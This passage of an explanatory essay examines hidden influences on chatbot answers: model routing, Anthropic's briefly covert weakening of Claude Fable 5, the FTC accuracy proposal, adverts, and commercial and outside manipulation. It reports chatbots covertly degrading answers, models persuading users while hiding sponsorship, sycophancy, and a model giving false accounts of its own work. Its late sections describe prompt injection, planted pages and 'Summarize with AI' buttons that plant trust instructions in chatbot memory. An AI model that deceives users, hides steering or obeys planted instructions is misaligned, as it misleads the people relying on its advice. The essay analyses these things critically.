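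After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back manually, so a later question in the same chat about a rental deposit also goes to the weaker model. Changing back may trigger the filter again if the flagged message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or choose another model.

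### A change of model without a label

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching models in the middle of ChatGPT conversations without notice. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave an explanation, which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted. Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might send a message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

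OpenAI had first presented this routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress. According to The Decoder, a user who examined the system found that harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona also often went to a stricter model. A second model seemed to receive requests that might involve something illegal. Other users reported similar results, though none could see OpenAI's rules. Critics called the practice patronising and complained that it mixed up child protection with restrictions on adults.

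Someone who typed "I'm scared, can this wait until tomorrow?" may therefore have reached a different model from someone who typed only "can this wait until tomorrow?" This complicates any test that changes one detail of a question. Adding "I'm scared" might change the advice because the model responds to fear, or because a different model answered.

A sudden change of tone is a reason to suspect that the chatbot has switched models, but a single model can also change its tone. Asking which model is active is also a weak check, because if each message is routed separately, the reply may describe the model answering that question rather than the one that wrote the advice.

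A month later, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) again gave signs of acute distress as an example of what triggers the routing. Sensitive parts of a conversation went to reasoning models, or to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI wrote that mental health experts had guided the changes, which were meant to calm conversations and point people to crisis services. It was also building a system to estimate users' ages and planned to use the under-18 version when it couldn't judge someone's age, so an adult could get answers written under rules for teenagers.

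The document doesn't mention a notice to the user. OpenAI has since replaced the models named in it, so the routing details have probably changed.

### What an answer leaves out

A rule can also remove one item from an answer and leave the rest intact, as in the comparison of the two drugs, which omits physiotherapy. The answer would be the same whether the provider wrote the rule into the system prompt or an employee added it without permission.

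Even when a user notices that an answer leaves something out, the omission is poor evidence of a rule. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the American law firm ZwillGen describes asking three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin D. Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford and mentioned Einstein only further down. The question is vague enough to explain this difference without a rule. The chatbots may, for example, have treated Einstein's foreign birth differently.

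Political restrictions are hard to detect for the same reason. Governments can press providers to change what their models say, sometimes in different directions. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), a joint submission by EFF and two other American campaign groups, quotes a 2025 presidential order on the AI that the federal government buys. The order lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act exposes companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes, which might push a model the other way. If a provider met either demand by changing the model it sells to everyone, a private user would get the changed answers without knowing why.

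A researcher could look for such a restriction from outside by asking many questions about the sensitive subject and comparing the answers with answers to similar questions about neutral subjects. A consistent difference would suggest a restriction, but it could also come from the training text, especially if censors had already removed material from it. If the answers changed soon after a new law took effect, and the model had not been replaced, that would be better evidence.

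### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was deliberately making some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse without telling users. The disclosure was a paragraph in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the measure applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable still answered these requests, but with interventions that limited its effectiveness and were, in the card's words, "not visible to the user". Users already saw a notice when the restrictions on biology and cyberattacks applied.

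Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided speeding up the work of those most willing to break its terms. Its published reason doesn't explain why the safeguard had to be secret. Secrecy can make the safeguard harder to get around, because a developer who gets a mediocre answer instead of a refusal may not realise that there is a reason to reword the request.

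The drawback is that honest users can't tell either. An engineer who gets bad advice on how to carry out a sound method may give up on the method when it fails. With a clear refusal, the engineer would have lost only a few minutes.

Researchers and developers protested within hours of the release on 9 June. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected that Anthropic was underhandedly taking away his access to the best tools. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its strongest model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the measure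 would harm medical research that depends on AI.

By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The spokesperson also warned that while the company refined the filters, they might wrongly flag more harmless requests.

Making the restrictions visible addresses Lambert's complaint that they were underhanded, but not Howard's complaint about who may use the model for what. Anthropic still restricts a narrow set of tasks, including the design of specialised AI chips, and now sends them to an Opus model with a label. Visibility also doesn't settle Ball's suspicion about the motive, because a company that feared reckless competitors could adopt the same filter as one that wanted fewer competitors, and their users would see the same answers.

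The public learned of the weakening from a document, not from the model's outputs. If affected requests were spread evenly, a user would have to send nearly 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of meeting the restriction once. In practice it affected a small group of AI developers, some of whom could have met it every day, but even they had no obvious way to recognise it. Comparing Fable with an older Claude model on the same hundred tasks might have shown that Fable was worse at only one kind. But if the safeguard had only lowered Fable to the older model's level, developers would have seen no difference on those tasks and could have assumed that the new model hadn't improved at them.

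The episode shows that a leading provider was able and willing to weaken answers covertly in one field, so users can't rule this out elsewhere. It is not evidence that Anthropic secretly weakened medical answers. Nobody knows how common the practice is, because outsiders hear mainly about the cases companies disclose. A provider that left the paragraph out of its system card might have kept the measure going much longer.

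### Why providers restrict answers

The main argument for such rules is that they prevent misuse. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and that it could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. A filter can't simply block dangerous research, because such research often resembles beneficial research. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. People with bad intentions can present their requests as ordinary research.

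Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad filter, knowing it would catch many harmless questions. Refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The filter had little effect on most people, since another capable model still answered a flagged question about a lab result. It affected professional biologists much more, and Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for their research. The estimate of the danger comes from the company's own assessments, and its August post gives no figure for how many harmful requests either version of the filter stopped.

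Rules also make sense where a model is unreliable. In spring 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A company that has seen this has good reason to send a distressed person's message to a more careful model. A chatbot that often gets rare drug interactions wrong also does less harm by refusing to discuss them than by guessing, if the patient can reach a pharmacist before taking the tablets. If someone has already taken both drugs at midnight, the refusal should at least include the number of a poisons helpline.

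Most of this supports having restrictions but not hiding them. Anthropic's biology filter showed a notice from the start, even though the company considers misuse in that field potentially catastrophic. Hiding a filter adds protection only against people who would use the notice to get around it, and it keeps everyone else from learning that they should look elsewhere.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

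The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed treating some hidden rules as deception. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published in July 2026, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1984 the agency has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

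According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC argues that AI companies have advertised their systems, openly or by implication, as giving the best answers reasonably achievable. Consumers have learned to trust those answers on health, money and much else, so they expect a system to aim for accuracy unless told otherwise. A company that steers its answers towards another objective without disclosing it is therefore probably deceiving them, whatever its motive. The FTC's draft gives the example of a developer who secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions.

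In support, the FTC cites a figure that users accept more than 90% of answers without checking them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces it to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. The figure suggests that hidden steering could do a lot of damage, but it is weak evidence about what people expect. People may not check an answer because they trust the company's aims, because little depends on it, or because they have no way to check.

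The draft distinguishes deliberate steering from honest error. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, inaccuracies caused by technological limitations generally don't raise the same concerns for the FTC. An outdated claim about drowsiness would therefore not be deceptive in itself, but a hidden instruction to play down side effects might be.

Companies can avoid liability by disclosing their other objectives. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service is not enough, and that a disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what users expect. A paragraph in a 319-page system card would probably not meet that standard, but a label on each affected answer comes much closer. It seems doubtful that naming the model only when a user asks would be enough.

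It's unclear, though, whether the draft would apply to these safeguards. According to ZwillGen, it exempts cybersecurity measures and measures that restrict speech the US Constitution doesn't protect. PPC Land points out that the draft doesn't define the boundary between ordinary safety training and ideological steering.

Critics also object that "accuracy" is too vague to enforce. ZwillGen argues that a model has no neutral default for a developer to depart from, because developers have to choose how it behaves at every stage. Training away a model's sycophancy, for instance, could be seen as overriding users' wishes or as making the answers more accurate. Public Knowledge and the other two groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, and that individual facts in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But they call the idea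 incoherent when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole.

This objection is convincing for questions such as who the most influential Americans were, and for much of the choice between two reasonable drugs. It is much weaker for specific false statements. If drug A commonly causes drowsiness, a company that told its model to deny this would be misleading patients under any sensible definition of accuracy. ZwillGen suggests asking what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence for the claim, which would cover this case without requiring the FTC to define the best possible answer.

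Other critics see the proposal itself as political. President Trump ordered the statement in December 2025 as part of his campaign against state AI laws, and in the FTC's announcement (2026) its chairman spoke of advancing the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The statement's examples of steering include "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think this marks one side of a political argument as inaccurate. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccine safety or climate science. A lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, a different kind of group, also objects, arguing in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) that the Constitution forbids the agency from acting as a "Federal Truth Commission".

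The draft also claims that federal law overrides state laws that would force a company to deceive, and gives Colorado's as an example. The privacy group EPIC responds in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying a consumer protection law is not deception and that only Congress could displace such laws. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the draft makes no meaningful case for overriding state law, but does set out a fairly aggressive theory for policing AI companies. Sayyed (2026) supports part of this theory in a comment on the draft, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception and citing earlier FTC cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

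The FTC had apparently not adopted the statement by the start of December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 29 November. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, since it would only announce how the agency means to apply existing law. The FTC can learn about hidden rules more directly by ordering companies to provide information. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, how they handle data and how they make money. That inquiry concerned children, but a similar order might reveal system prompts and filter rules that no user could discover by asking questions.

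## Commercial aims that shape answers

The FTC asked the seven chatbot companies how they make money and how they keep users safe. Commercial aims can affect an answer in four ways. A company may sell advertising beside the answer. The model may read promotional text before it answers. The provider, or a firm that offers the model under its own name, may instruct the model to favour a product. Training may reward the model for winning users' approval or keeping them in the conversation, which shifts its answers without favouring any seller.

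For the patient choosing between two drugs, a labelled advert for drug A is open persuasion, a hidden instruction to recommend it is manipulation, and training the model to win approval is structural influence. Promotional text that the model reads is harder to classify. It is structural influence if it reaches the model only because nobody kept it out, but manipulation if someone put it there to tilt advice that looks neutral.

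### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the free version and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have no adverts. In March the company announced trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, with more countries to follow. People on the free version can turn the adverts off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

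OpenAI's central promise is that adverts do not influence the answers. It labels each advert as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. It chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier adverts, so someone looking for recipes may see an advert for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI does not allow adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", so a patient who asks about drug A should not see a drug advert.

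OpenAI's promise about health is weaker than its promise about independence. It lists independent answers, private conversations and user control as things that "will always remain true", but it promises to exclude health topics only during its test, and it plans to expand as its safeguards mature. Its examples of sensitive topics don't include law or personal finance, so someone asking about a rental deposit or a loan can't be sure the exclusion covers their question.

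| What OpenAI promises | What a user can check |
|---|---|
| Adverts carry a label and stand apart from the answer | Whether the visible adverts do, but not whether the answer itself promotes something |
| No adverts near health topics | Whether one appears beside a health question |
| No adverts on the Plus and Pro plans | Whether any appear |
| Users can control their adverts | The settings and the list of adverts shown |
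| Advertisers can't see conversations | Nothing |
| Adverts don't influence answers | Very little |

A single advert beside a question about drug A would show that the exclusion had failed, though a month without one wouldn't prove that it always works. Influence on the answers is much harder to check. Suppose someone asks where to put their savings, and ChatGPT recommends the same type of account as the advert underneath. The advertising may have influenced the answer, but the question alone could also explain the match, because OpenAI chooses adverts to fit the conversation. The user could turn the adverts off and ask again many times, but would then have fewer free messages for the test.

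Users can't trace where their data goes either. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, cites a finding by Jazlan and colleagues that popular assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, share consumer data with companies such as Meta and Google for advertising and analytics. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's promise, which concerns what advertisers can learn about a person's chats.

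### Advertisements that the model reads

In *Ad-verse Effects*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested what happens when the text a model receives includes an advert. According to Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026), doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, which the team gave to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models sometimes received the case alone and sometimes with a real, clearly labelled drug advert immediately before it. The patient's details and the possible treatments stayed the same.

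When the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advert and 47.6% of the time with it. In four model-case pairs, the share rose from 0% to 100%. With twelve models and 33 cases, there were at most 396 pairs, so complete reversals were probably rare. The team collected 258,559 responses over four experiments, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference. But all the responses concerned the same 33 cases, and results might differ for other illnesses.

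The adverts mostly shifted choices between drugs that were all medically appropriate. The patient at home faces this kind of choice. If the chatbot has read an advert for drug A, it may steer the patient towards that drug with an answer that contains nothing a doctor would call wrong.

Suppose that the study's percentages applied to 1,000 such patients. With the advert, 476 of them would receive a recommendation for drug A, compared with 350 without it. If the advert never turned a model against the drug, about a quarter of the 476 would owe their advice to the advert, and none of them could tell whether they were in that quarter. The recommendation is also weak evidence that the model read an advert, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.36. A patient who put the chance of this at 10% beforehand should raise it to about 13%. (A choice between two drugs may well produce different percentages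 from a choice among four.)

In a subset of answers written in ordinary prose, only 29.9% mentioned the advert. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) adds that written answers that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advert's claims, while other answers repeated 19.4%. Part of that gap would exist even without the advert's influence, because answers that recommend a drug usually list its benefits, as adverts do. Mahmud Omar, the study's first author, was surprised by how reasonable the answers often looked.

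In the preliminary version of the paper, the average shift towards the advertised drug was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. These figures may have changed before publication, and they apply only to the models and conditions in the study. Still, the 2-point shift suggests that a model can process an advert with little effect on its recommendations.

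ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* also reports that the models in the study generally resisted adverts for clinically inferior drugs and for products without good evidence. The researchers didn't examine whether the changed advice affected prescriptions, costs or anyone's health. A patient still needs a doctor to prescribe drug A, but a doctor who considers both drugs suitable has little reason to object when the patient asks for it.

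The team also placed the adverts itself rather than testing a working advertising system. If OpenAI keeps adverts out of the text that its model reads, the 47.6% figure is not evidence about adverts in ChatGPT. It does show what could happen if that separation failed, or if a search tool passed the model a web page containing adverts. Testing a real product means using it as customers do, so *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* put 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as well as to the interfaces that programmers use. But a tester who doesn't know which adverts the model has read still can't make the Mount Sinai comparison.

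A model may also favour a product when nobody has advertised anything. Before the researchers in the Mount Sinai study advertised a drug, the models already chose it 35% of the time, whereas an even split among four drugs would give 25%. That drug may often have been the best choice, or the training text may have covered it more fully. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that 41 models recommend, warns that, whatever the cause, a model can become "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer". The audit can't determine which treatments the models should have recommended, so it doesn't show that their preferences are wrong.

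Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) worry in *Advertising and large language models* that both open and subtle advertising could influence which clinicians, tests and treatments patients choose. The Mount Sinai results support that concern for treatments, but they don't cover whether patients act on the advice.

### Instructions to favour a product

A firm that controls a chatbot's system prompt can tell the model directly what to sell. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how this affects people's choices. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly treated a random fifth of the books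 as sponsored, so people choosing without influence should have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
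| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the models to persuade had a much larger effect, and they did so partly by disparaging the alternatives. They praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives or emotional language, but participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats about the others or described them flatly. The models picked these tactics themselves, so the researchers can't be certain that the tactics caused the choices. False claims were rare. If the same approach worked for medicines, a chatbot that favoured drug A could give accurate information but dwell on the side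 effects of drug B, and a patient would probably take the extra warnings for medical caution.

More than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even when they had been warned beforehand and each promoted book was labelled "Sponsored". That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because judging by the standard errors in the paper, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers also tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labels in February, so random assignment can't rule out other differences between the two groups.

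When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models wrote less about the sponsored books and treated the others more evenly. This made them less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict. Only 14.6% of participants reported any steering, though those who did identified the promoted books with 68% accuracy. Most participants missed the steering because nothing made them suspicious, and a patient reading a sensible comparison of two drugs would have just as little reason to suspect it.

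To test whether steering left people worse off, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers' conclusion that the models created genuine conviction goes a little too far, because the test compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would otherwise have picked. Someone who values the sponsored book at two dollars, but would have valued the other at five, still keeps the sponsored one and loses three dollars' worth of enjoyment. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so the measure may be too crude to detect such a loss.

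The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall in the search group was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Learning about the steering therefore changed some people's minds, but most kept to their choice.

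The experiment's results don't apply directly to medicines. Choosing the wrong novel does little harm, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up online. A patient has more at stake and can ask a pharmacist. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and a real advertiser who matched products to each person's tastes might persuade more people.

Because the sponsored books were no worse than the rest on average, the experiment can't show whether a model would promote something plainly worse for the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues studied such conflicts of interest in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of their work, most of the 23 models they tested recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the repeat, ten models that anyone can download received only a soft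 nudge towards the sponsor but still recommended the sponsored option in at least 465 of 1,000 trials. In all 465, they dropped the recommendation when the user asked for a comparison. A minority of the 23 models didn't favour the expensive flight, which suggests that a provider can train a model to resist such a nudge.

All five models in the book experiment were about equally persuasive, whereas the Mount Sinai team found large differences between providers. The two results are compatible. Developers train models to follow the system prompt, so most will probably sell when it includes an instruction to sell. An advert that only describes a drug contains no instruction, and models may differ much more in how they respond to it.

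A firm can also influence a recommendation by choosing which question the chatbot asks. Suppose drug A causes less weight gain than drug B but more drowsiness, and the two cost the same. The chatbot asks, "What matters more to you, avoiding weight gain or keeping the cost down?" The patient truthfully answers "avoiding weight gain", and the chatbot recommends drug A. The recommendation fits the patient's answer, but the chatbot never asked about drowsiness, which matters because the patient drives to work. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated shop.

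In Li's simulation, a language model asked an imaginary shopper one question about two products. A second program, which didn't know which product was sponsored, then made the recommendation. After neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When Li told the first model that the shop would benefit from one product but to stay helpful, none of the choices changed. When he told it to leave out the rival product's main advantage, the share rose to 70%. A separate model checked 20 of these recommendations and judged all of them consistent with the shopper's answers, although in five the shopper ended up noticeably worse off than with the better product.

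Li's test is very small, he invented the shoppers' preferences, and AI tools did much of the drafting of what he calls an exploratory report. The test can't show that real companies do this. His mild instruction had no effect, whereas a soft nudge in the flight experiment shifted many recommendations. Li's mild instruction went to a model that only asked questions, and in 39 of the 40 cases it still asked about both features on which the products differed.

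### Training on approval

A chatbot can serve its provider's commercial aims without promoting anything, because people are more likely to return to a product they like. Human ratings can train a model to agree with its users even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the message "I'm probably just tired, can this wait?" The first reply agrees, and the second correctly recommends going to hospital tonight. Assume every rater who recognises the danger picks the second reply, and two-thirds of the others prefer the first.

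If 40 raters recognise the danger, the warning gets their votes and 20 others, and wins 60 to 40. If only 10 recognise it, the warning gets their votes and 30 others, and loses 60 to 40. With these invented numbers, the agreeable reply wins whenever fewer than a quarter of the raters recognise the danger. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on subjects that raters find hard to judge, which are largely the subjects where users can't check the answers either.

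Training can then magnify a modest majority, because the chatbot's model learns to produce whatever the preference model scores higher. A 60 to 40 vote for agreeable answers could produce a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone. The result may be less extreme, because developers usually limit how much this stage of training can change the model.

A company may also train its chatbot on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a return visit. The company can ask paid raters to check a medical claim before they vote, but a user who gives a thumbs-up knows only that they liked the reply. If their symptoms later turn out to be serious, the rating doesn't change.

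A sycophantic model, unlike an ignorant one, may have the information it needs to disagree. In *large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, gave models illogical medical requests. GPT-4 and similar models consistently complied and produced false medical information, although they had the knowledge to see what was wrong with the requests. Further training on such requests improved the responses. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that adding medical knowledge alone may not fix the problem.

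OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in spring 2025 shows that a company can act quickly when sycophancy becomes obvious. Milder forms are harder to measure. In the borderline cases of the ChatGPT Health test, only slightly more than half of the changes in advice were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changes that followed friends or relatives playing the symptoms down should have gone that way if the model had simply been trying to agree with them. This looks more like general sensitivity to wording than flattery, although the test used fixed written cases, not worried people arguing for the answer they wanted.

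For the two-drug question, sycophancy leaves a different pattern from sponsorship. A sycophantic chatbot may recommend drug A to a patient who writes "my sister did well on drug A" and drug B to one whose sister did well on drug B. It would be repeating each patient's own hint as medical advice, but its recommendations across thousands of patients might split evenly, and someone who counted them might conclude that it was impartial.

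### Whether reputation and subscriptions protect the user

Commercial aims can also favour accuracy. Subscribers can cancel, and a provider known for bad medical advice would lose customers to its competitors. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro users see no adverts, so OpenAI has to persuade them every month that the service is worth the price. Secret promotion is also risky for the provider. In the book experiment, learning that they had been steered put people off their choices more in the chatbot groups than in the search group, which suggests that people feel more let down by a chatbot than by a list of results. Outsiders can uncover what no individual patient could, as the Mount Sinai team did by comparing the same cases with and without an advert.

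Customers can reward only the quality they can observe, which weakens this argument. Economists call medical treatment and car repairs credence goods because buyers often can't judge their quality even after receiving them. Much of a chatbot's advice is also a credence good. A patient who never learns which drug was better will probably renew the subscription because the chatbot is quick, clear and pleasant to use.

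The book experiment provides some evidence of this gap. People who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page, but were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. In March 2026 OpenAI called the early results of its advertising test encouraging, citing no effect on its measures of consumer trust and few people dismissing the adverts. Those results are similarly limited, because they would look the same whether the adverts had no influence on the answers or an influence that nobody noticed.

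Even a provider that measures accuracy carefully may miss commercial influence. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early experiment with personalised advertising inside chatbot answers, found that telling models to include adverts lowered their scores on certain standard tests by only about 2%. If a chatbot steers patients from one suitable drug to another, its accuracy score may not fall at all.

A company's concern for its reputation therefore protects someone asking whether symptoms can wait more than it protects a patient choosing between two drugs. If a chatbot told people with strokes to go to bed, some of those harmed would sue or go to the press. A patient taking a suitable drug that works reasonably well is unlikely to complain.

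A company's promises can also change with its finances. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with adverts once called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", and that these models are expensive to run while revenue lags behind usage. They suggest that regulators may need to separate recommendations from commercial objectives, and that independent auditors should examine system prompts and the behaviour of models. An auditor with that access could test whether adverts ever reach the model that writes ChatGPT's answers, which a user could not do by repeatedly asking ChatGPT about drug A.

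## Deliberate manipulation

A company that secretly tells its chatbot to push certain books is manipulating its customers. Other people may also want to steer a chatbot's answers, and not always to sell something. An outsider can plant text for the chatbot to read or remember. An employee of the provider, or the provider itself, can rewrite the instructions behind every conversation. The model may also mislead people in ways nobody asked for, because of something it learned in training.

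| Manipulator | Means | Cost | Likely target | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Web pages, or links that write to the chatbot's memory | A few hours' work or a free plugin | Anyone who asks about the topic or clicks the link | An ordinary recommendation, perhaps a new entry in the memory settings |
| Insider or provider | The system prompt or further training | Very little for someone with access, until they are caught | Every user | Strange replies if done badly, nothing if done well |
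| Business that deploys the model | Its own system prompt | A few sentences of text | Its own customers | A helpful adviser |
| The model itself | Habits learned in training | Nobody pays for it | Whoever gave it a task | A false account of its own work |

The book experiment showed what a business can do with a few sentences in a system prompt, and the same method works for aims other than sales. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. When a candidate's chatbot argues for the candidate, that is open persuasion, because anyone who opens it expects this. It becomes manipulation if the chatbot poses as a neutral guide to the election or as a fellow voter.

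### Planted pages and poisoned memory

Planting content is easy because anyone can publish a web page. Marketplace, an American business programme, describes a researcher who invented a brand of deodorant and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. The public knows about this case only because the researcher set it up. A shopper who received the recommendation would have seen nothing to distinguish the invented brand from a real one.

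Deodorant is probably an easier target than medicine, because no other page contradicts what someone writes about a brand they made up. A false claim that drug A never causes drowsiness has to compete with official leaflets and thousands of articles. The risk is greater for unusual medical questions. If the patient asks whether drug A is safe with a particular herbal supplement, a planted page may be the only one on the subject.

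A planted page can contain claims or commands. Engineers call hidden commands prompt injection, and providers have become better at blocking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks delivered through outside content, up from 96.23%. In separate tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks tried to make the model steal data, destroy files or send money. Defences against commands don't stop a page that falsely states that drug A doesn't cause drowsiness, because the page contains no command. The model would have to recognise that the claim is false.

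Chatbots can also help write the planted pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The version tested, which had received less safety training, did better than Claude Opus 5 and almost as well as Claude Mythos 5.1. Marketers can't normally get that version, but the result suggests that a shortage of writers will not limit such campaigns for long.

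Text planted in a chatbot's memory can affect answers long after the user has forgotten where it came from. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's own chatbot with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the chatbot stores the second instruction, it treats that instruction as the user's own preference. A patient might click such a button under an article about insomnia in March and still get answers that favour that website when asking about two prescriptions in November.

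Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Some requests only asked the chatbot to treat the company as an authority, while the most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

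These are counts of attempts, not of altered answers. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between chatbots and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. It also sells security software, so it has some reason to emphasise the danger, and 31 companies is weak evidence for its suggestion that the practice is already widespread. But the count may also be too low, because the researchers looked only at links in email traffic and would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

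Microsoft discovered the practice from the links, not from slanted answers. Users can find a poisoned memory more easily than a planted page, because most chatbots list their stored memories in the settings. But an entry such as "Trusts this health website" may look harmless, because the patient could easily have typed it once.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

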